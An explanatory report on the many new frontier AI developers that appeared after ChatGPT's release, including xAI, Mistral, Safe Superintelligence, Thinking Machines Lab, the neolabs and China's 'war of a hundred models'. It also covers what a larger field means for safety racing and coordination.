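# New frontier AI developers after ChatGPT, and what a larger field does to safety, racing and coordination

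## What is a frontier AI developer, and what did ChatGPT show?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of the day. In November 2022 perhaps five organisations fitted that description. On 30 November one of them, OpenAI, released the chatbot ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Over the next four years many more organisations set out to build models of the same kind, among them xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and dozens of firms in China. Some people who study AI safety worry that rivals in a hurry may test their models less thoroughly, and that it is harder to get many companies to agree to hold back than a few. Others would rather have many developers than leave a powerful technology to two or three.

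### What these organisations build

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text. One model can summarise a report, answer a question or write code, with no separate program for each job. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) attributes this flexibility to training on broad data at immense scale. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights determine the probability of each possible next word, given the words so far. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text through it, compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this billions of times.

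After this process, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers add a second stage. OpenAI (2022) described its version when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to train a separate "reward model", which scores an answer roughly as a person would, and then adjusted the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. It repeated this cycle several times. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

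Training and running a model takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Zhang Xin, co-founder of a Chinese computing company, put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $12 million for one month-long run on an existing cluster of a thousand chips (Lin, 2023, *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*). That is one person's estimate for a model from 2020, and frontier costs have grown a great deal since. Cost is a large part of why there are so few frontier developers.

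A newcomer can avoid some of the cost through two shortcuts, both of which depend on another developer having already paid to train a stronger model. If that developer has released open weights, meaning the model's trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The other shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The newcomer sends a rival's model many questions and uses the answers as training examples.

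The frontier also advances, so a developer can fall behind it without its models getting any worse. A company that today matched OpenAI's best model of November 2022 would be years behind. It might still find customers if its model were cheap. In July 2026 many businesses were turning to less sophisticated models, including open ones from China, to keep their costs down, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The market for AI can therefore grow while the number of frontier developers stays small.

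### The field in November 2022

Until that month it was hard to say which developer was ahead, because developers picked their own tests. When Liang and colleagues at Stanford University collected the published results, they found that the average model had scores on only 17.9% of the tasks they considered central, and that some prominent models had no test in common. They then ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tasks under the same conditions. The table lists a leading model from each organisation, plus two well-known models they did not test, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher.

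| Developer | Model | Parameters | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | text-davinci-002 | undisclosed | programmers, through OpenAI's paid service |
| Anthropic | Anthropic-LM | 52 billion | closed |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | TNLG v2 | 530 billion | closed |
| Google | PaLM (not tested) | 540 billion | closed |
| DeepMind | Gopher (not tested) | 280 billion | closed |
| AI21 Labs | J1-Jumbo | 178 billion | programmers, through a paid service |
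| Cohere | xlarge | 52.4 billion | programmers, through a paid service |
| Meta | OPT | 175 billion | open weights |
| BigScience, a research collaboration | BLOOM | 176 billion | open weights |
| Tsinghua University | GLM | 130 billion | open weights |
| Yandex | YaLM | 100 billion | open weights |
| EleutherAI, a volunteer group | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | open weights |

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on accuracy, robustness (whether the model copes with typing errors in the question) and fairness (whether it copes with a change of dialect). The Microsoft and Nvidia model came second on accuracy and fairness. Anthropic's model was in the top three on all three measures, although it was less than a tenth the size of the Microsoft and Nvidia model and Anthropic was less than two years old. Liang and colleagues attributed much of this to the second stage of training, which OpenAI and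 Anthropic had applied and the others had not. Size was a poor guide to rank, and a young company with the right people could get near the top. The open models trailed the others on every central task, though the gap had narrowed considerably over the previous year.

Liang and colleagues expected PaLM and Gopher to be quite accurate too. Adding them gives about five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepMind (owned by Google's parent company but still run separately), and Microsoft working with Nvidia. This count is a judgement, and a stricter or looser reader could get four or seven. The last column of the table matters more, because it shows that hardly anyone outside the industry had ever used one of the strongest models. Most were closed, and OpenAI's best was a tool for programmers.

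### A demonstration more than an advance

Technically, ChatGPT was a modest step. OpenAI called it a "sibling" of InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and said it had trained both with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Other companies also had chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* compared ChatGPT with Google's LaMDA, which a Google researcher had come to believe was sentient, and with DeepMind's Sparrow, which also learned from human feedback and, unlike ChatGPT at the time, could look things up on the internet.

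ChatGPT's new features were its conversational format, free access and availability to anyone with an account. OpenAI expected little from it. According to a Forbes account that Willison (2025) quotes, the company had decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot in favour of more specialised products, and reversed course in November only after those failed to catch on internally. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes. Some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to another press report on Willison's blog.

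ChatGPT in fact reached a million users within five days, Fortune (2023) reported. UBS, a bank, estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users in January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to Hu's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, BNN Bloomberg reported, and later that year one of its product leads gave a figure of 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). These figures are not directly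 comparable, because UBS's are estimates, with January's drawing on web-traffic data, while the billion is OpenAI's own count across all its products, including its programming tool. Even so, ChatGPT's growth would look much the same after any plausible correction.

The people in the betting pool who guessed 100,000 had better access to the technology than almost anyone, so they knew what the model could do but misjudged how much other people would want it. Even ChatGPT's makers learned something new about demand from its release, while everyone else learned about capability and demand at the same time.

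ChatGPT's launch was a capability demonstration, a public event that shows many people at once what AI can do. An entrant is a developer that starts up or turns to frontier models after such an event, and an incumbent is a firm that was already in the field. Within 200 days of the launch, more than 30 companies and institutions had joined what Lin called an AI model "arms race". That count includes both entrants and incumbents such as Google and Microsoft, which had been building large models for years.

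### The earlier cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

Before ChatGPT, new developers had already appeared in reaction to existing ones, on a smaller scale. DeepMind dates from 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which compiles messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. A month afterwards Altman proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", and in December 2015 the founders announced OpenAI, according to OpenAI's timeline. Musk was still worried about DeepMind in 2016, when he wrote that the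 company was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

Altman's argument has two premises, that nobody can stop AI and that it matters who gets there first. Any founder can make the same argument about whichever developer is leading, including OpenAI. Each person who acts on it also slightly strengthens the first premise, by adding another developer that would have to agree to stop. One reader who commented on the archive started from the same premise but concluded that a person can accept that AI will come and still decline to hasten it.

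Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had built GPT-3, so they had seen a large model work two years before the public could. The company's reasoning about its own role is close to Altman's. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it says that it might prefer slower progress but has to prepare for the outcomes it anticipates rather than the ones it hopes for.

Some people were thinking "someone will build this, and better us than them" well before ChatGPT. A handful of well-connected people in California acted on that thought in 2015, and a group of colleagues from one laboratory did so in 2021. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone with money or talent could have the same thought.

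### Why numbers might matter

The worry about a crowded field relies on an idea from game theory called a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can each win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of the fuel. Neither can then gain by raising its price alone, because drivers would cross the road, although both would earn more if both charged more.

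A race to the bottom on safety has the same structure. Rivals cut safety in response to one another until all are less safe than each would like. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the steps in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. One company spends less on testing and moves faster, improving its expected place in the race and worsening everybody else's. The others then cut back to recover their places. The ranking ends up about the same as if nobody had cut anything, but every system is riskier. Drivers benefit from a price war between petrol stations, whereas a race to cut safety can harm people who never bought the product, much as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians.

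This conclusion assumes that coming first is worth a good deal, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Often it is not, since a company that comes later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The evidence from ChatGPT is mixed. In early 2023, Hu reported, analysts expected the launch to give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, and its lead in users has been enormous. But by 2026 OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, according to BNN Bloomberg. Pressure to be first also does not always cause a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early too, but they do not skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market penalize them for failures. As of 2019, AI companies faced much weaker versions of all three.

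They also say that rival companies are more likely to hold to a safety standard if they trust one another, if all gain from holding to it, if a company that complies loses little when another cheats, if cheating brings little advantage, and if everyone suffers when everyone cheats.

This argument needs only two companies. It explains why a race might happen, but not whether ten developers are worse than three. That depends on what each additional developer changes. It may give the others a reason to take more risk or move faster, or it may be too far behind for them to care. Entrants might also copy the safety norms that the incumbents had begun to adopt (testing and published commitments), ignore them, or give the incumbents an excuse to drop them. If developers ever wanted to slow down together, each new company would be one more party to persuade, trust and check on.

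## Which developers were founded in the United States and Europe, and where are they now?

The best-known Western companies to enter the field after ChatGPT's release are xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. All four set out to build general-purpose models. Mistral released its first model within five months of its founding, while Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling anything. A larger group of start-ups followed in 2025 and 2026, many with other aims.

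| Company | Founded | First model | Months taken | Valuation, with its date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | November 2023 | 8 | $250 billion, February 2026, press reports of its sale to SpaceX |
| Mistral | April 2023 | September 2023 | 5 | €11.7 billion, September 2025, announced |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none by late August 2026 | – | about $30 billion, 2025, press reports |
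| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | July 2026 | 17 | $12 billion, July 2025, announced; $40 billion in later talks |

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, puts these companies and the leaders on one scale. It combines nine tests, and office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. Developers cannot easily train their models for it, because 60% of the index uses questions or answers that the test-makers keep private. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, ahead of every newcomer.

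### xAI

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and incorporated xAI in March 2023. He announced the company that July with eleven co-founders, who had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto. In November 2023 xAI gave some users an early version of its chatbot, Grok. Unlike most founders, Musk already owned a social network, X, which supplied Grok with recent text and an audience.

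xAI announced funding rounds of $6 billion in May 2024, $6 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026. A large part of its spending went on data centres. The first, in Memphis, Tennessee, started up in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and xAI says it took 122 days to build. This spending brought xAI to the front for a time: Grok 4 came first on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in July 2025.

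In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI for $250 billion, according to press reports. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each deal, so neither price shows what an outsider would have paid. The January 2026 funding round is a better guide to xAI's value because outside investors took part, and press reports put that valuation at about $230 billion. By the time of the SpaceX deal, about half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

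SpaceX also bought Cursor, a tool programmers use to write and edit code with AI models. By early December 2026 it had renamed the tool Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026). Cursor had built its business partly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so SpaceX acquired a sales channel that its rivals had been using. A developer with a weaker model can gain customers this way, but owning the tool does not improve the model.

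Some of Grok's recent results are respectable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 ranking from Design Arena, where people compare websites built by different models without knowing which model built which. Grok 4.5 was fifth, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (2026).

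Musk's admission deserves more weight than his prediction because making it went against his commercial interests. Even if the prediction comes true, Grok 5 might not lead. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, so Opus 5.5 was no longer the top-ranked model when Musk spoke.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind, and the other two from Meta, where they had worked on Llama, Meta's family of open models. In June, before they had a product, they announced a €105 million seed round (a start-up's first large investment). In September they released Mistral 7B, a model with open weights and about 7 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size.

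Mistral had little money, so starting with a small model made sense. It cost far less to train than a frontier model, and Mistral could compete with other small models instead of OpenAI's best. Mistral later released larger models and kept the weights of some of them closed, including Mistral Large, which it released in February 2024 through its own paid service and Microsoft's cloud.

Mistral announced funding rounds of €385 million in December 2023, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, led the last round and became Mistral's largest shareholder. Together with the seed round, these rounds total about €2.8 billion. That is a lot for a European start-up but little for a frontier developer, roughly a tenth of what xAI raised in the three rounds above.

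Two imperfect sources indicate where Mistral's models stood in late 2026. The first, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), reports a test in which models had ten hours to speed up 69 small programs of the kind that run calculations on AI chips. Mistral Large 4 solved 50.25 on average over four attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60, and the best Chinese model in the comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 60.5. Mistral Large 4 is therefore a capable model, but this is one narrow test, and a rival company chose to publish it.

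The second clue covers more kinds of work. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that a model scoring 31 on the Intelligence Index would become the highest-scoring open model from outside China once its developer released the weights. Mistral's ranked open models therefore score below 31, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. This comparison doesn't cover any models whose weights Mistral keeps closed.

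### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. SSI has offices in California and Tel Aviv. Its stated purpose is to build only a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It has no revenue and does not intend to sell AI products in the near future, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which compiles Western press reports.

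SSI announced a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and other investors, at a valuation of $5 billion. It has announced no ordinary funding round since. Press reports described another $2 billion in March 2025, and the Wall Street Journal put the company's value that year at about $30 billion. PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, estimated that SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026, but the company has confirmed only a small part of that.

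智东西 counted 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn, which would mean SSI has raised more than $200 million per employee. The count is probably too low, since some staff at a secretive company may not list their jobs. Even with several times as many people, SSI would have far more money per head than Mistral. Gross, one of its founders, left in June 2025, after which Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president.

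In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Bloomberg and the Financial Times put the investment at $5 billion, but the companies did not disclose the amount. SSI also gets access to a large number of Nvidia's chips, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future computing systems.

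Nvidia said it made the deal after looking closely at SSI's confidential research. This is some evidence that the research is promising, since few other outsiders have seen it and Nvidia employs people able to judge it. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI needs, so it has reasons to invest even in a developer that might fail. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. Until SSI releases a model or lets someone independent test one, outsiders cannot measure how capable its models are.

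### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati spent more than six years at OpenAI, where she became chief technology officer and led the development and release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. She founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with other former OpenAI employees. In July the company announced a seed round of about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD took part.

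The company's first source of income, well before it had a model of its own, was Tinker, a tool that customers use to train existing models further on their own data. Thinking Machines runs the computers, and the customer supplies the examples and decides what counts as a good answer. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses Tinker to improve AI on financial tasks, according to *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026).

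Thinking Machines also lost people quickly. One co-founder left for Meta in autumn 2025. In January 2026 five employees left within a week, including Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, whom the company fired. Four of the five went to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. By then, less than a year after the founding, three of the six co-founders had left. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, took the departures as a sign of how fiercely AI companies compete for talent. Experienced researchers are such a start-up's main asset at first, and a larger company can hire them away one at a time.

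Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for any given piece of text, a design called a mixture of experts that makes a large model cheaper to run. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens (words, parts of words, and similar small pieces of images, audio and video). It called Inkling "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt.

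Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch instead of modifying another company's model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of training used some data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even with $2 billion and a staff of former OpenAI researchers, the start-up found this limited distillation from earlier models useful.

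Progress since then has been fast. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines introduced on 5 November, scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, up from 13 for the earlier Inkling-Small. It matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and cost $1.18 per task, compared with $7.77 for Gemini. Its abilities are uneven. It scored 25% on a coding test that measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's changes, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium setting. But it scored only 13% on a test of working through a computer's command line, compared with Sonnet's 30%.

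The company kept the weights closed at first and planned to release them once outside testers had finished their safety checks. In one task the company reported, Inkling 2 Small had to improve a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote its own tests, prepared the data, compared several training methods and corrected its mistakes. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426, and reduced the smaller model's prediction error on new data by about 15%.

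Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini later that month. It is small enough to run on a laptop and scored 20. A comparison in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) shows how hard it is to compete with an incumbent on price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at $0.15 per task, while the Mini cost $0.59 per task. Thinking Machines is more likely to appeal to customers who want to modify a model or run it on their own machines, which OpenAI's closed models do not allow.

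Thinking Machines Lab's valuation is uncertain. In January 2026 the company was seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion. On 3 September The Information described talks about a round of $1 billion or more, which would value the company at $40 billion or more before the new money. It later put the round at between $5 billion and $6 billion. Nvidia would supply about half. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) traced the details to Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. Andreessen Horowitz is an existing shareholder and has an interest in a high valuation, so this is weaker evidence than a completed sale.

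Two months later the company was still in talks, now to raise $5 billion at the same $40 billion valuation, according to a Business Insider report cited in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026). The last valuation the company has announced is $12 billion, in July 2025.

### The neolabs of 2025 and 2026

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab became the pattern for the neolab, the trade name for a research-led AI start-up that raises very large sums before it has a product. Respected researchers leave a large developer and propose a direction it was not pursuing, or was pursuing too slowly, and investors pay for the staff and compute to try it. Ghaffary describes neolabs as trying to build more advanced AI that can compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits some of them well, but others have different aims.

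| Company | What it works on | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | general-purpose models with open weights | $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, October 2025 |
| Humans& | general-purpose models that help groups of people work together | $480 million at $4.48 billion, January 2026 |
| AMI Labs | models of how the physical world behaves | $1.03 billion at $3.5 billion before the new money, March 2026 |
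| Flapping Airplanes | training AI with less data and compute | $1 billion at $6 billion, October 2026 |
| Periodic Labs | physics, chemistry and new materials | $300 million, September 2025 |
| Mirendil | AI for scientific research | $200 million, June 2026; $1 billion, November 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | AI for machine learning, science and engineering | $1.2 billion, December 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | robotics | at least $1 billion at about $20 billion, reported talks, October 2026 |

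Reflection AI is the closest to a conventional frontier developer. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded it in 2024. It first worked on programs that write code, then turned to large open models as an American alternative to Chinese ones. Humans&, whose founders include former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google, also wants to train general-purpose models. It wants a model that remembers the people it works with and helps them coordinate, whereas most chatbots serve one person at a time.

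AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company in Paris, uses a different method from the others. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that a system trained to predict the next word will not reach human-level intelligence. AMI Labs is building "world models", which learn, for instance from video, to predict how a situation will change. If he is right, today's leaders have put most of their money into the wrong method, and a newcomer might overtake them without first matching their language models. The leaders' recent progress in mathematics and programming does not help his case, though his argument is mainly about understanding the physical world.

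Flapping Airplanes started in late 2025 to train AI with less data and compute, and its valuation rose fourfold between January and October 2026, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). If it found a method that sharply cut the need for compute, many more organisations would be able to reach the frontier, unless the incumbents adopted the same method and used their larger data centres to stay ahead. The outcome would depend partly on whether the company published its method.

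Other neolabs focus on a particular field. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs to build laboratories where robots run materials experiments proposed by AI. The results become training data that rivals can't find on the internet. Physical Intelligence makes models that control robots. In October 2026 it was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion and still had no revenue, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), which drew on a Bloomberg story. Neither company needs to match OpenAI's chatbot to succeed, and neither adds much to the number of frontier developers.

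Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who were also senior AI figures at Google. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists machine learning among the fields in which the company wants its AI to solve problems. Dean reports that the company has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) try to improve its models and infrastructure.

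If those loops worked well, they could give a company of 43 people some of the research capacity of a much larger one. Dean says his staff's productivity per person is at least ten times what the founders have seen elsewhere. He does not say how he measured this, and he made the claim while announcing a funding round and hiring. The company has shared early results with a small group of other firms. A method for automating AI research would matter to every frontier developer, even if the company never sells a general-purpose model.

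The investors in Discovery Loop include Alphabet, Google's parent company, and LeCun, who has his own neolab. Overlaps like these are common. Nvidia has invested in xAI, Mistral, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, which all train their models on its chips, so some of each investment comes back to Nvidia as sales. The companies are managed separately and decide for themselves what to build and release, but they depend on a small number of investors and one main chip supplier. The field is therefore less dispersed than it looks from the number of companies.

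## What was China's "war of a hundred models"?

The "war of a hundred models" (百模大战) is a Chinese nickname for the rush to build large language models that followed ChatGPT's release. Colville's *Hundred Model War* traces the phrase to developers and entrepreneurs in early 2023. One of them said on a podcast that March that China clearly needed its own large model and that competition would eventually leave a few strong ones. State media adopted the phrase, and by September a senior Tencent executive was using it too, The Japan Times reported. It recalls the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a celebrated communist campaign against the Japanese army in 1940. The rush produced hundreds of models, and by late 2026 a small group of companies was still competing with the American leaders.

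### Before ChatGPT

China was building large models well before 2023. In a 2017 plan, the government aimed to match the world's best AI by 2020 and to make original breakthroughs by 2025, and the number of Chinese models rose sharply in 2021. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a review from the research organisation GovAI, studied 26 of these models and found that government, companies and universities had often worked on them together. Zhipu, for example, spun out of Tsinghua University, and Tsinghua's GLM was among the open models that Liang and colleagues tested in 2022. Zhipu was already in the field when ChatGPT appeared, though people usually list it with the start-ups of 2023.

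In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, given the 2017 plan. Chinese developers had a new reason to hurry just as chips, their most important input, became harder to buy.

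### The rush of 2023

By June 2023 China had many large models, but most were unimpressive. Lin reported one entrepreneur's remark at a Shanghai forum that the dozen or so language models from the previous few months were all very similar. A listed company complained that its system crashed as soon as it connected to a model from one of the internet giants. SenseTime, one of China's best-known AI firms, said it had just over ten customers for its large models. The price of training chips had risen by more than 25% in six months, and nobody had yet trained a large model on commercially available Chinese chips.

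Companies had several reasons to build a model anyway. Whoever made one that caught on across China stood to make a fortune. Some also wanted to look active. Another entrepreneur quoted by Colville explained that a company without a model seems inactive when every industry summit is about embracing AI. Building one was also cheaper than it looked, because a newcomer could start from Meta's open Llama models.

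From August 2023, the government decided which models the public could use. It approved a first batch of eight that month, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI model glut is a 'significant waste of resources'* reported that by March 2024 more than 200 firms had applied and the government had approved 117 models.

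MERICS, a German research institute, blames heavy regulation for China's late start, whereas Colville says loose regulation let so many companies in. Both can be right. The rules on training data and output delayed companies without keeping the field small, because companies needed approval only to release a model to the public. In the spring of 2023 a company could train a model and announce it at a press conference, but most people in China had to wait until at least August to use one.

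### How many models were there?

Published counts range from 79 to more than 300. One widely repeated figure, "over 200", is third-hand. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) took it from the state-run Global Times, which took it from the state broadcaster.

| Date | Count | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2023 | 79 | models released in China with more than a billion parameters | Lin |
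| September 2023 | at least 130 | large language models, according to the brokerage CLSA | The Japan Times |
| March 2024 | 117 | models with government approval for public use | Tom's Hardware |
| March 2024 | about 100 | models substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT, according to government statisticians | Colville |
| May 2024 | over 200 | large language models, with no definition | Lim |
| July 2024 | over 300 | large language models, with no definition | Colville |

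Some of the increase is real growth over fourteen months, and the rest comes from differences in what people counted. A threshold of a billion parameters is low, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The count of approvals leaves out any model that a company had not yet cleared for the public. CLSA's 130 leaves out the dozens of models for particular industries that companies had announced, which linked to a core model. One developer can also add several models to a total by releasing the same design in different sizes, as Alibaba did in 2025 with the eight versions of Qwen3.

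None of these figures counts developers or shows how many were near the frontier. The official figure of about 100 comes closest, but "substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT" was a generous description in March 2024, when ChatGPT's best model was far ahead of the one it had launched with. The number of Chinese companies racing OpenAI was probably much smaller.

No one seems to have counted how many of the models were built on another firm's work, either. MERICS says that many Chinese models relied on open designs, especially Llama, and Meinhardt and colleagues say that many laboratories at first built on Llama and its architecture. These descriptions cover two different practices. A company can take Llama's trained weights and adjust them with its own data, which is cheap. Or it can borrow only the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts fit together, and train new weights from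 scratch, which costs about as much as training an original design. Colville describes a third kind of dependence, on OpenAI's technology, and notes that even the web pages of several Chinese chatbots looked like copies of ChatGPT's.

### The price war and the complaint of waste

When products are similar, customers tend to choose the cheapest. In mid-May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its best model, Doubao Pro, at 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens, or about 11 US cents for 750,000 English words. ByteDance said this was 99% below the industry average. On 21 May Alibaba cut the prices of some of its models by up to 97%, and a few hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses. iFlytek, which makes a chatbot called Spark, followed the next day, but its price was still about 26 times ByteDance's.

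The large companies could nearly give their models away because they had other income, from advertising, online shopping or cloud computing, which start-ups lacked. Tom's Hardware expected the big firms to buy their smaller competitors or drive them out of business. OpenAI then cut off programmers in China from 9 July, and Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba offered discounts to win over its former customers. Two years later, Chinese developers were still competing aggressively on price, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026).

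People had been predicting a shakeout since 2023, when investors warned of one in September. In *China's crowded and closed generative AI market is facing a shakeout*, Pan quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who expected the cost of computing to push smaller companies out. Yan Junjie, the head of the start-up MiniMax, thought about five companies would end up doing most of the development.

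The best-known critic was Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said the models had helped China catch up, but that the competition had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". He wanted companies to spend less effort on general models and more on finding uses for them.

Li had an interest in this argument, since Baidu already had a leading model and would have gained from a smaller field. He still had a point, because China was short of chips, and when a hundred companies each train a similar model, most of that computing produces nothing new. But nobody knew in 2023 which companies deserved the chips. An official rationing them would probably have chosen Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and is unlikely to have chosen DeepSeek, then an obscure offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

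### DeepSeek's R1

That offshoot was DeepSeek, led by Liang Wenfeng and funded by his hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. R1's ability and low running costs shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history.

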